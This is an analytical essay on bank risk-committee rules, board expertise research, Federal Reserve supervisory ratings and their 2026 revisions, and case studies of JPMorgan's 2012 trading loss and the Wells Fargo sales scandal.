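In January 2012 the Federal Reserve proposed requiring at least one independent director on the risk committee, the chair, and asked whether it should require more. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2014), which explains the final rule, describes the replies. Two commenters wanted more independent directors to give the committee more varied experience. Others argued that managers on the committee could improve its discussions. The agency kept the minimum at one and encouraged banks to consider appointing more.

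The final rule also relaxed the test of expertise. The 2012 proposal would have required one member to understand risk management at banks, be able to judge how a bank applied it, and have experience developing risk procedures, measuring risks and testing controls. Commenters replied that hardly anyone had done all of this and that banks would run out of candidates. The final rule requires only experience in "identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures", which a director could have gained at a securities firm or an insurer. Banks with less than $50 billion in assets could also appoint someone from a large, risky company outside finance, until Congress exempted banks of that size from the requirement in 2018.

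Two commenters wanted members to have continuing training in risk management. The Federal Reserve supported the idea but decided the benefits would not justify the burden of requiring it. It said it expected all members to understand the principles of risk management, and committees at the most systemically important banks to have more members with a deeper understanding. But these expectations appear only in its explanation of the rule.

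The final rule also dropped a proposed requirement that the framework overseen by the committee include specific risk limits for each line of business. Such limits might have helped a director with no background in trading by giving her something concrete to ask about.

### The European rule and the FDIC's proposal

In the European Union, every member of a significant bank's risk committee must be a non-executive and must have the knowledge and skills to understand and monitor the bank's risk strategy. Non-executives are not always independent, since they can include a former chief executive or a large shareholder's representative. The European Banking Authority's guidelines therefore ask for an independent chair and a majority of independent members at the banks most important to the financial system. An American committee made up mostly of the bank's managers would not meet the European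 requirements, even if it met the American ones.

In October 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed guidelines that would have gone further than Regulation YY. They covered the state-chartered banks it supervises that have at least $10 billion in assets. Each bank would have needed a risk committee and a board with a majority of independent outside directors. The guidelines would also have addressed the conflict between shareholders and the public by requiring directors to consider the interests of depositors, creditors, customers, regulators and the public as well as those of shareholders.

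Banks objected that the guidelines conflicted with state company law and blurred the line between directors and managers. Two of the FDIC's five board members voted against the proposal. One of them, Travis Hill, was acting chairman when the agency withdrew it in March 2025.

### Financial experts and risk before the crisis

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. This complicates the case for expert directors, which seems obvious from examples like Lehman Brothers. In 2007 Lehman had directors from theatre and broadcasting but only one with earlier experience in banking.

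In their earlier working paper, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010) followed between 193 and 322 listed firms a year from 2003 to 2008, all with more than $1 billion in assets. Three-quarters were commercial banks and most of the rest were savings and loan associations. They counted a director as an expert if he or she worked at a financial firm, had a finance job elsewhere, invested professionally, or taught finance, accounting, economics or business. Directors who had retired from such jobs also counted.

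Even under this broad definition, experts made up only 22 percent of independent directors in 2003 and 27 percent in 2008, and about a quarter of the firms had none. Just 12 percent of the experts, or roughly 3 percent of all independent directors, were commercial bankers.

Bank shares in the sample lost an average of 40 percent over 2007 and 2008. A share of experts one standard deviation higher was associated with a further loss of about 5 percent. This link disappeared in the full sample once the researchers accounted for property lending, mortgage securities and reliance on deposits, but it held for the larger half of the firms, those with assets above roughly $3 billion. Many of these banks would be far too small for today's risk committee rule to apply.

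Among the larger banks, those with more experts also entered the crisis with less capital. The number of experts had no clear link with property lending, which suggests that boards had more influence over how a bank financed itself than over which loans it made. Across the sample, firms with more experts had more volatile share prices before the crisis and better returns in 2006. Having a risk committee or a CRO had no link with volatility.

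Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2011) offer two explanations in a summary of their work. Experts may understand better than other directors how a gamble can benefit shareholders at others' expense, as the risky plan did in the earlier example. They may also be more comfortable with complicated products because they know them, and so let the bank take on more.

These explanations call for different remedies. More capital should change experts' advice if they correctly judge that risk suits shareholders, but if they are overconfident, it would cushion the losses and might not stop the mistakes. Two European studies also linked board expertise to higher risk. Apergis (2019), in *Financial Experts on the Board*, found this at UK banks, especially large ones, along with better performance. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background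 on Banks' Risk-Taking*, found it without better performance at 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. They suspect overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on these boards, which seems plausible because a cooperative has no traded shares whose price risk-taking could raise.

A third possibility is that a bank recruits experts because it already plans to take more risk. Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked friendly experts to approve their plans, but they accept that a bank's appetite for risk could explain both its choice of directors and its losses. They also cannot rule out that the same banks would have done worse without the experts.

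Fernandes and Fich (2009) found the opposite in a sample of 398 US banks. Banks whose outside directors had more financial experience had better stock returns during the crisis, were less likely to fail and received less bailout money. Minton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the choice of banks and partly to how Fernandes and Fich measured expertise, which was by directors' average years of experience in banking. An economics professor could count as an expert in Minton and colleagues' study but have no experience by Fernandes and Fich's measure.

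Regulation YY requires experience of managing risk at financial firms, which is closer to years in banking than to a general finance background. The results are also more favourable for committees than for whole boards. Ellul and Yerramilli linked financial experience on the committee to smaller crisis losses, and Stulz and colleagues linked risk expertise on voluntary committees to fewer bad loans. The evidence therefore somewhat supports the rule's emphasis on practical experience, but gives little support to the idea that any director with a finance career will make a bank safer.

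### What independent boards did in the crisis

The most detailed evidence on independence comes from *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012), which Aebi and colleagues cited. The study covers 296 listed banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. It records each firm's board make-up in December 2006 and its stock return from January 2007 to September 2008, and compares firms within the same country. It counts any non-executive director as independent, which is looser than the American test.

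The average firm's shares lost 29 percent. In the published version, Erkens et al. (2012) estimate that returns were about 4 percentage points lower at firms whose boards had 10 percentage points more non-executives. Firms with more independent boards also wrote down more of their assets, though they may have admitted their losses sooner.

Boards with more independent directors do not seem to have encouraged more risk before the crisis. Independence had no significant link with share price volatility before the crisis or with Moody's estimate of the chance of default. Minton and colleagues found lower volatility at US banks with more independent directors. The poor returns seem to come from the new equity that firms with more independent boards raised during the crisis. Fifty-seven of the 296 firms raised equity. When Erkens and colleagues left out these 57, the link between independence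 and poor returns was no longer significant.

Share prices fell by 2 percent relative to the world market around the announcements of these share sales, while the cost of insuring the firms' debt against default fell by about 0.04 percentage points. Investors apparently thought creditors had become safer at shareholders' expense. Among firms with similar earlier returns, those that raised more equity were also less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis, though this result is statistically weak.

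This is among the better evidence that outside directors changed what executives did, but it is a correlation, and Erkens and colleagues warn against treating it as advice on regulation. The firms also raised equity after the losses had started, whereas a risk committee is supposed to act earlier. Directors must know about a dangerous trade to stop it, while the shortage of capital that called for new equity was visible to everyone by 2008.

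### JPMorgan Chase's trading loss

JPMorgan Chase had a risk policy committee made up entirely of outside directors when it lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. The London traders responsible worked for its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out.

JPMorgan's risk committee had three members that spring. James Crown, the chair, ran his family's investment company and had left the investment bank Salomon Brothers in the 1980s. David Cote ran the manufacturer Honeywell, and Ellen Futter ran the American Museum of Natural History. None had run risk management at a bank. Under the 2014 rule, Cote's experience could have qualified him as the expert at a bank with less than $50 billion in assets, but not at JPMorgan. Crown might have qualified, since the rule does not require the experience to be recent.

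The bank had done well a few years earlier despite its directors' inexperience. Minton and colleagues counted only two financial experts among its 12 independent directors at the start of the 2008 crisis. Yet its subprime losses were $1.3 billion by January 2008, compared with $18 billion at Citigroup, according to company reports that Erkens and colleagues cite.

In 2012 the committee's more immediate problem was that managers had not kept it properly informed. A Senate subcommittee later counted more than 330 breaches of the Chief Investment Office's risk limits between January and April. In late January the office adopted a new model that cut its reported value at risk, an estimate of what it could lose on a bad day, by about half. The traders kept adding to their positions. In January 2013 a group of the bank's own directors who had reviewed the episode reported that managers had not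 told the risk policy committee about the growing risks in good time. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that senior managers had also failed to keep the audit committee properly informed about weaknesses in how the office valued its trades.

Expertise would have helped the committee mainly in knowing what to ask for. A former trader on the committee might have known to ask for a list of limit breaches in every unit, including one that supposedly invested spare cash. She might also have wondered why reported risk had halved while the positions were growing, although she could not have challenged a model change that nobody had mentioned.

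Shareholders could respond only after the loss. Before the annual meeting in May 2013, Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors, recommended voting against all three members of the risk committee. They kept their seats with between 53 and 60 percent of the vote, a very poor result for directors who had no opponents. Cote and Futter left the board that July, and Crown stayed. The vote gave directors elsewhere a reason to take the job more seriously, but shareholders would have had little reason to punish a committee that let the bank take the same risk and make money.

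In September 2013 JPMorgan appointed Linda Bammann, a director with the missing experience. She had been the bank's deputy head of risk management until 2005, and had earlier run risk management at Bank One while Jamie Dimon was its chief executive. She had left JPMorgan long enough before to pass the three-year employment test. She knew how a large bank measures its risks and where managers might hide them, but she had also worked for Dimon, whose decisions she would now oversee.

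Banks often have to choose between expertise and independence because the pool of candidates is small. US law generally bars executives and directors of one large bank from serving at another, so most people with recent experience either work for a competitor or used to work for the bank itself. Requiring at least one member to be both an expert and a complete outsider would be more practical than requiring it of every member, which would leave many seats empty. It would also prevent a bank from relying on its chief executive for the committee's expertise. The other outsiders would still need their own sources of information, such as automatic reports of broken limits. JPMorgan's traders broke their limits for months, and a short list of those breaches would have given the museum president on its risk committee something to ask about.

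## Supervisors' guidance on boards and their governance ratings of large banks

A bank can comply fully with Regulation YY even if its risk committee meets only four times a year and has no effect on how the bank is run. Federal Reserve examiners are supposed to distinguish such a committee from an effective one. They read the committee's papers, talk to directors and managers, and give each large bank a confidential rating that depends partly on how well the board oversees the bank. Since late 2025, the Federal Reserve has reduced the consequences of a poor governance score, and federal supervisors have narrowed the grounds on which examiners can order a bank to correct a weakness.

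### What examiners look for in a board

Examiners judge boards against the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021), usually known by its number, SR 21-3. It applies to American holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. In the Federal Reserve's description, an effective board does five things:

- It sets a clear strategy and a risk appetite that matches it.
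- It tells senior managers what information the directors need.
- It holds senior managers accountable for carrying out the strategy within the risk appetite.
- It supports the independence and standing of the risk function and internal audit.
- It keeps its own membership and committees suited to the bank's size and risks.

The Federal Reserve gives examples of good practice under each heading. The risk appetite should be detailed enough for the CRO to derive limits from it. Before the bank enters a new business, directors should consider whether its risk function could handle the new risks. Directors should help set the agenda for their meetings. They should also look for information outside those meetings, for instance by talking to staff more than one level below the chief executive, so that the chief executive isn't their only source.

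The fourth heading matters most to a CRO. The risk committee should ask why serious or repeated breaches of limits happened and what followed. It should oversee the risk function's budget and staffing, which Regulation YY does not mention, and the board should act if managers make decisions without considering the function's views. The board should also set nonfinancial performance goals for the CRO, and both financial and nonfinancial goals for the chief executive and the heads of businesses. But the guidance does not call for directors to approve the CRO's dismissal, a protection in the OCC's heightened standards.

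The Federal Reserve also wanted to stop asking directors to do managers' work. A companion letter, *SR 21-4 / CA 21-2*, identified 27 older letters for possible revision or withdrawal because they contained expectations that did not fit a board's core responsibilities or that blurred the line between directors and managers.

The Federal Reserve still included SR 21-3 in its compilation of rules and guidance in February 2026 and does not seem to have withdrawn it since. A board that departs from the guidance breaks no law, so the guidance matters mainly through its effect on the bank's rating.

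### The large-bank rating

The Federal Reserve adopted its current rating system for large institutions in 2018. It applies to bank holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets and to the American holding companies of foreign banks with $50 billion or more. Examiners give each firm separate scores for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, but no overall score (Federal Register, 2025). The governance score covers the board, the managers of the main businesses, the independent risk function and internal audit. At the eight American firms that the Federal Reserve considers most important to the financial system, it also covers plans for recovering from a crisis.

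| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| Broadly meets expectations | Any weaknesses are unlikely to threaten the firm's soundness |
| Conditionally meets expectations | The firm has material weaknesses but can fix them in the normal course of business |
| Deficient-1 | Weaknesses put the firm's future soundness at significant risk, and fixing them usually takes a material change to its business or practices |
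| Deficient-2 | Weaknesses threaten the firm's soundness now, or have already made it unsound |

A single serious problem can be enough for a Deficient-1 rating in governance. For example, if a bank's commercial property business has ignored its limits for a year, examiners may give the whole bank that rating even if every other business is well run.

The scores help determine whether a firm is "well managed". A bank holding company that has this status and enough capital, and whose subsidiary banks also meet both tests, can become a financial holding company. It may then underwrite and trade securities, and may buy certain other financial companies without asking the Federal Reserve first. If it stops being well managed, it can lose this freedom and the faster handling of some applications, even if the Federal Reserve does not revoke its standing as a financial holding company. One commenter,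 who thought the Federal Reserve overstated the benefits of relaxing the rating, pointed out that it had never revoked a firm's standing.

Banks that lost their well-managed status between 2020 and 2025 increased their assets by an average of about 3.5 percent in the year before the downgrade and 1.1 percent in the year after it. Banks that kept the status throughout grew by 6.7 percent a year. The downgrade may have restrained growth by blocking acquisitions that executives had planned, but the downgraded banks were already growing slowly, and the Federal Reserve acknowledges that the problems behind the downgrade, or the work of fixing them, may explain some of the further decline.

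### What one weak score costs

Until January 16, 2026, a firm rated Deficient-1 in any of the three areas lost its well-managed status. The Federal Reserve also presumed that it would take enforcement action, which can range from a private agreement to a public order. It then relaxed both consequences.

| Scores | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All three at least "conditionally meets" | Well managed | Well managed |
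| One Deficient-1, the other two at least "conditionally meets" | Not well managed, enforcement presumed | Well managed, enforcement possible |
| Two or three Deficient-1 | Not well managed, enforcement presumed | Not well managed, enforcement possible |
| Any Deficient-2 | Not well managed, enforcement presumed | Not well managed, formal enforcement presumed |

A bank with deficient governance can therefore still legally count as well managed. Several critics objected that Congress had ruled this out. The Bank Holding Company Act requires a good overall rating and "at least a satisfactory rating for management, if such a rating is given", and they regarded the governance score as in effect a management rating. The Federal Reserve replied that it had never designated any of the three scores as a management rating, because all of them cover aspects of management. For example, examiners scoring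 capital also consider how well the firm plans for its capital needs.

The Federal Reserve had already taken this position in 2018. But the label had little practical effect then, because a firm with a deficient score in any area lost the status anyway. The label now determines whether a bank with a deficient board or risk function can still expand freely. Even if the legal argument holds, the governance score comes closest to what most people would call a rating of management.

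The agency accepted that the change might slightly increase risk-taking and weaken a bank's incentive to fix a single problem quickly. It argued that banks would still fear a further downgrade to Deficient-2, that examiners could still take enforcement action, and that a Deficient-1 rating would count against a bank's application to expand if the underlying problem was relevant. But some deals need no application once a bank counts as well managed.

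### Did the banks improve?

The share of large banks that were not well managed rose from 2020, sharply in 2023, and the number began to fall after early 2024. The Federal Reserve's reports in those years described weaknesses mainly in governance and controls, while most large banks met its expectations on capital and liquidity. By the third quarter of 2025, 17 of 36 firms were still not well managed, and the other 53 percent were. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) puts the well-managed share in the Federal Reserve's mid-2026 report at roughly 80 percent.

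Most of that last increase came from the new definition. The Federal Reserve applied it to scores from the third quarter of 2025 and found that the number of firms falling short on the large-bank rating would drop from 17 to 10. That would raise the well-managed share of the 36 firms to 72 percent even if no bank improved. Reaching 80 percent would take about three more firms. The new definition therefore accounts for roughly seven of the ten additional well-managed firms. The count is approximate because the 80 percent figure is rounded and the set of firms may have changed slightly.

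Well-managed status under the Act also depends on the ratings of a firm's subsidiary banks and, for foreign firms, of their American operations. When the Federal Reserve included these ratings, 14 firms still did not qualify under the new definition. The rating change alone therefore allowed as few as three firms to expand.

The other upgrades could reflect better management, but the examiners' approach had also changed. In late October 2025 the Federal Reserve told them to concentrate on material financial risks and give less attention to procedures. *Supervisory Developments*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's mid-2026 report, attributes the jump in January 2026 to the revised definition. It does not distinguish earlier upgrades that followed from banks fixing problems from those that followed from examiners coming to see problems as less important.

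The earlier deterioration in ratings is hard to interpret for the same reason. Supervisors had good reason to be stricter after several large banks failed in the spring of 2023, and examiners may have applied the scores differently even though the definitions had not changed. Rising interest rates had also exposed real weaknesses at some banks that year. Each bank's scores are confidential, and the public totals do not show how much of the change came from each cause.

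The Federal Reserve argued that the old rating had been too harsh by comparing firms' ratings with their capital. In the second quarter of 2025, large firms that were not "well managed" had risk-based capital ratios about 3 percentage points higher than those of well-managed firms. One commenter replied that Congress had made "well managed" and "well capitalized" separate tests because a bank can have plenty of capital and incompetent managers. The comparison is also statistically weak because a bank that stops growing after a downgrade and keeps its profits will see its capital ratio rise even if its management does not change.

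### Fewer grounds for a formal finding

Examiners summarize their view of a bank in a rating and use a matter requiring attention (MRA) to tell it what to correct. They send the MRA in writing to the board as well as to management. For urgent problems, they issue a "matter requiring immediate attention". A bank that does not act risks a lower rating or an enforcement order.

Guynn and Williams (2026), who led the Federal Reserve's supervision staff, set a higher threshold for these findings in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*. Unless a violation of law is involved, examiners may now issue an MRA only if a weakness has done significant harm to the bank's financial condition or, if not fixed in time, would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to it. Enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires both the probability and the harm to be "abnormal",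 which means substantially higher than significant.

An examiner who found that a bank's CRO heard about new products only after their launch could once have ordered the bank to change its approval procedure simply because it was unsound, even if no product had lost money. Under the new test, the examiner needs evidence that leaving the procedure alone makes serious financial harm reasonably likely. Guynn and Williams give two examples of harm that would clearly qualify: a loss that leaves the bank less than well capitalized and a large outflow of cash in a short time. Smaller harms may also qualify, since the staff were still working on the tests, but it is hard to tie one late consultation to any particular loss.

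If the weakness does not meet the threshold, the examiner can make a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore. Staff can also refer a potentially serious risk to their superiors if the existing tools do not adequately address it. The vice chair for supervision can grant exceptions to the test.

Under the changes, a bank that finds a serious weakness itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair will normally receive an observation instead of an MRA. This could help a CRO persuade a reluctant business head to admit a problem early instead of waiting for examiners to find it. Guynn and Williams also require examiners to write findings in plain language, specific enough that a typical employee can tell what is wrong and what would count as fixing it. That should help directors with no background in banking.

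Other changes make supervision depend more on the bank's own controls. Examiners are normally expected to accept the internal auditors' conclusion that the bank has fixed a problem, and to close the finding without waiting to see whether the fix lasts. If it doesn't, they can issue a new finding. This is reasonable where internal audit is strong, but examiners now have less scope to criticize a weak audit or risk function before it causes serious harm.

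The old procedure for checking banks' fixes was slow. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026) examined findings from reviews that each covered several large banks. For most of these findings, staff took several months to finish checking a bank's fixes after it submitted its evidence. Some findings therefore stayed open when the bank might already have fixed the problem.

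In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing its open safety-and-soundness findings against the new principles. The 41 largest banking organizations had 457 open findings of all kinds at the end of 2025, about 11 each. By the end of March supervisors had closed some because the banks had fixed the problems, and closed or downgraded others because they did not meet the new test. The number had already begun to fall in 2025. *Federal Reserve Reports Decline in Open Supervisory Findings Across All Bank Portfolios* (National Law Review, 2025) linked that decline to both the shift in priorities and banks fixing problems. A lower count in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that governance has improved.

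The OCC and the FDIC adopted a similar policy as a formal rule in August 2026, effective November 2. It ties their formal findings to material financial harm or violations of law. The rule should last longer than the Federal Reserve's memo, which replaced one issued six months earlier. A new vice chair could have staff rewrite the memo, while the OCC and the FDIC would generally have to propose a new rule and take public comment before changing theirs.

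### The weight of management in CAMELS

Banks, unlike their holding companies, receive a CAMELS rating. Examiners score capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5, then choose an overall score rather than simply averaging the six. Under the version in use since 1996, they give management special consideration, on the reasoning that good managers can deal with problems that have not yet appeared in the other scores.

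Guynn and Williams told Federal Reserve examiners in April to stop giving management more weight than the other rating components. In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the banking agencies agree on common standards, proposed reducing management's weight in all the agencies' ratings. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) presents this proposal as part of a wider effort to focus ratings on material financial risks. The proposal does not appear to be final, since Hogan Lovells Cadwalader still described the work on supervisory ratings as ongoing in late October.

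The proposal would not by itself let a bank with a poor management score count as well managed. Suppose a bank scores 3 for management and 2 for everything else. An examiner who gives management no extra weight is more likely to award an overall 2, which is satisfactory. But CAMELS, unlike the large-bank rating, has a component called management, and the Bank Holding Company Act requires that score to be satisfactory too. The 3 would therefore keep the bank from counting as well managed and could limit its parent company's expansion. A better overall score would still help the bank in other ways, since many supervisory decisions depend on it.

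### Process findings and early warnings

Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision who ordered the Federal Reserve's changes, believes that examiners had lost sight of the largest risks. In *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation*, a January 2026 speech to California bankers, she said that well-intended practices can drift toward "subjective, politicized, or tangential issues" and draw attention away from what makes banks fail. Examiners have limited time, and bank staff who are rewriting a policy manual have less time to study the bank's interest-rate risk.

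The interviews with committee chairs partly support this argument, because regulatory matters took up about half of their committees' meeting time. But to show that minor findings crowded out major ones, the reformers would need evidence of what examiners and directors neglected while dealing with the minor ones. Both sides cite Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. One commenter on the rating change argued that the bank's supervisors had pursued many minor management issues and failed to get its main financial weaknesses fixed. Others pointed out that the bank's parent company would have counted as well managed under the new definition.

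The critics' main argument is that a bank's accounts record losses only after they happen, while a bank whose board does not receive reports of broken limits is in danger before then. One critic told the Federal Reserve that governance lapses are leading indicators of larger breakdowns, and that the governance score is the main way to judge how managers will handle new risks that nobody can yet quantify. Others cited research by the agencies suggesting that supervisors' ratings predict a bank's future performance better than financial figures alone. The Federal Reserve did not dispute the research and agreed that ratings provide valuable information.

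Bank failures are hard to predict, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission complained that supervisors' ratings had not predicted them before the 2008 crisis. Even if the ratings predict failure well on average, the management score may contribute less to that prediction than the scores for assets or liquidity.

JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss shows why the choice of threshold matters. An examiner who had found the hundreds of limit breaches early that year would have had clear evidence of weak control but no large loss to point to. The eventual loss of more than $6 billion came nowhere near making the bank undercapitalized, and JPMorgan still earned a profit of about $21 billion that year. A reformer could say that the bank was never in danger, so examiners had more important things to look for. A critic could reply that the same failure of control might have been fatal at a smaller bank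 or with a larger position, and that nobody could have known in January how large the position would become. The critic has the better case on repeated limit breaches, which are easy to detect and serious whatever the eventual loss, but the reformers are more persuasive about incomplete paperwork.

### Does closer supervision lower risk?

Supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, so simply comparing banks that receive more and less attention would make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using the Federal Reserve's division of the country into twelve districts. Records of examiners' hours showed that the largest banks in each district received extra attention, even after accounting for size, complexity and risk. A bank with $20 billion in assets might be among the largest in one district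 and rank much lower in another.

The researchers matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The top-ranked banks' loans were less risky, their results were less volatile, and they suffered less when the whole industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. These results are more encouraging than the evidence on the risk committee mandate. They also suggest that supervision can remove risks that earn a bank little, as Stulz expects a good risk committee to do.

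The study still relies on matching, so the largest banks in a district could differ from their counterparts in ways the data did not show. It also measures how much attention banks received, and cannot separate hours spent on boards and procedures from hours spent on loan files. The 2026 reformers want examiners to spend less time on boards and procedures and more on loan files. This could make supervision more effective if most of the benefit came from reviewing loan files, but could lose some of that benefit if it came from making directors and managers answer for their controls.

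Bowman's reorganization may also affect how much attention supervisors give each bank. In October she announced that the Federal Reserve would begin grouping supervision into five regions instead of twelve districts, although Hogan Lovells Cadwalader reports that examiners will stay with their current banks. If supervisors continue to give more attention to the largest banks in their area, a mid-sized bank that was among the largest in its old district could receive less in a bigger region.

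## Wells Fargo's sales scandal and the 2018 limit on its growth

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its board oversight and risk management. The Federal Reserve had never imposed such a limit on a bank before. Branch employees had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission, and managers had not told the board how many people the bank was dismissing for doing so.

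Wells Fargo already had the chief risk officer and board risk committee that the post-2008 rules require. Michael Loughlin became chief risk officer in 2010, and the board created the committee in 2011. The case is an imperfect test of Regulation YY because the rule applied to large banks only from January 2015, when the misconduct was past its peak. But the committee received its most misleading briefing in May 2015, after the rule took effect.

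### How sales targets produced false accounts

The fullest account of the scandal is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four independent directors prepared with the law firm Shearman & Sterling. The bank's retail business, the Community Bank, measured its success largely by how many products it sold to each customer. Its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and her planning chief, Matthew Raphaelson, set sales targets that rose almost every year. Staff called them "50/50 plans" because the planners expected only half the regions to meet them.

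Managers passed the targets down to branches and ranked employees against one another. In some areas they phoned several times a day to check on sales. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. But most of the employees who admitted misconduct blamed pressure from managers and seldom mentioned the bonuses. Many feared losing their jobs.

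Unwanted accounts also made the next year's target harder to meet. Suppose customers want 800 new accounts a year, but a branch opens 1,000 to meet its target. If the target then rises by 10 percent and demand stays the same, the branch has to open 300 unwanted accounts, up from 200.

Some bonuses depended on customers putting money into their new accounts. Employees got around this by moving a customer's money from an existing account into a new one without asking, or by briefly depositing their own.

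The share of new Wells Fargo accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012. Reports of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and the resulting dismissals and resignations rose from 61 to 447. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle investigations by two federal agencies and the Los Angeles City Attorney. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* put the number of unauthorized accounts at up to 2.1 million. The bank raised its own estimate to about 3.5 million in 2017, after reviewing a longer period.

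The false accounts barely affected the bank's results. Removing all the suspect accounts would have lowered the reported number of products per customer, about six, by no more than 0.04. The accounts also earned little in fees. Many managers therefore saw the problem as employees cheating a bonus scheme and overlooked the misuse of customers' names and personal details. An examiner applying the Federal Reserve's 2026 test of significant financial harm might have struggled to justify a formal finding unless the conduct clearly broke the law.

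### A risk officer who worked for the business she checked

Wells Fargo left most risk management to its business units and told their heads to run the units as if they owned them. Senior managers believed this approach had helped the bank come through the 2008 crisis fairly well. The retail bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported directly to Tolstedt. She had only a secondary reporting line to the central risk staff, and that line did not run to Loughlin himself until late 2013.

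Loughlin could not order a business to change anything. He could try to persuade its managers, or take the matter to the chief executive, a committee of senior managers or the board. In 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the retail bank's West Coast branches, told him that the sales targets were unrealistic. He asked the retail bank to explain its targets to the senior managers' committee that September and found the presentation poor. He also spoke at a meeting of Stevens' regional managers, two of whom told him about the pressure to sell. Tolstedt then told Stevens to stop talking to Loughlin. He thought this was ridiculous, but he did not have sales practices listed as a significant risk for the board until early 2014.

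Loughlin had the title, the rank and access to directors, but he depended on Russ Anderson for much of what he knew about the retail bank. Colleagues told the investigators that Russ Anderson was "running interference" for Tolstedt. Wells Fargo treated the risk officers inside its businesses as part of the first line of control, so it could have an independent CRO and still leave the daily checking to someone who worked for Tolstedt.

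Loughlin also misjudged the problem, so more authority would not have solved everything. In April 2014 he was surprised and concerned to learn that the retail bank had dismissed about 1,000 people for sales violations the previous year. By December he was telling the chair of the risk committee that Tolstedt had made very good changes. Two months later the bank lowered sales practices from a "high" to a "medium" risk in its risk report, and he advised directors not to cut anyone's pay over them.

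The internal auditors did no better. When they reviewed the bonus plans in 2012, they mainly read the plan documents and did not ask branch staff how the plans worked in practice. In December 2013 they rated the retail bank's procedures for catching sales misconduct as effective because the bank was finding and dismissing offenders. They also rated the unit's risk culture "strong" in both 2013 and 2014. They thought the business should find out why employees were cheating, but Tolstedt's team blamed the employees.

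### What the risk committee heard, and when

| Date | What directors were told | What managers knew |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | Audit committee papers mentioned sales misconduct among other staff offences, but did not present it as a major risk | An internal memo had projected 680 cases for 2004, up from 63 in 2000 |
| February 2014 | Sales practices were a high and rising risk | The chief executive, John Stumpf, had known since late 2013 that about 1 percent of retail staff lost their jobs over sales violations each year |
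| February 2015 | The risk had fallen to medium | 1,293 people had been dismissed or had resigned in 2014 |
| May 2015 | An investigation had led to 230 dismissals | The total was 1,229 for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014 |
| May 2016 | The audit committee received totals of 1,327 for 2014 and 960 for 2015 | The bank had held such figures for years |
| September 2016 | About 5,300 people had been dismissed since 2011 | The directors learned this from the bank's settlement with a federal agency |

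The May 2015 meeting is the clearest example of managers withholding information from the committee. The Los Angeles City Attorney had just sued the bank, and the risk committee had expressly asked for the total number of dismissals. A draft of the presentation showed that the retail bank had dismissed about 1 percent of its employees for sales violations in 2013 and 2014, but somebody removed the figure during a call between the retail bank and company lawyers.

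None of the participants the investigators interviewed could remember why. E-mails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, argued the figure was unreliable, although the head of internal investigations had defended the data. The committee heard only about the 230 dismissals and came away believing the problem was largely confined to Southern California.

Loughlin, who was on vacation when managers prepared the presentation, had heard the figure of about 1,000 dismissals more than a year earlier. Yet the directors said the 230 dismissals were the first large-scale ones they had heard of. Loughlin spoke regularly to the committee's chair, Enrique Hernandez, so the separate reporting line that regulators value was in use, but the committee did not receive the most important number through it.

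Hernandez did challenge the managers. He complained that Tolstedt's April 2015 presentation was too superficial, and later believed that she was deliberately misleading the board. In December 2015, he and the lead independent director, Stephen Sanger, told Stumpf over dinner that she could no longer lead the retail bank effectively. But in February 2016 the directors responsible for pay accepted Stumpf's argument that she should be treated like the other executives. She kept her job until the end of July 2016.

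The directors had reason to tell the story this way, since it places most of the blame on managers who deceived them. Hernandez and Sanger were two of the four directors who ran the investigation, and Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called such reports only nominally independent. *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (Bloxham, 2017) argued that the report failed to identify the scandal's root causes. The directors did concede that they should have demanded more detailed plans, centralized the risk staff sooner and pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt.

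Institutional Shareholder Services recommended voting against 12 of the 15 directors in April 2017, according to Fox Business's *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. All 15 kept their seats, though Hernandez received only about 53 percent of the vote.

### The Federal Reserve's order

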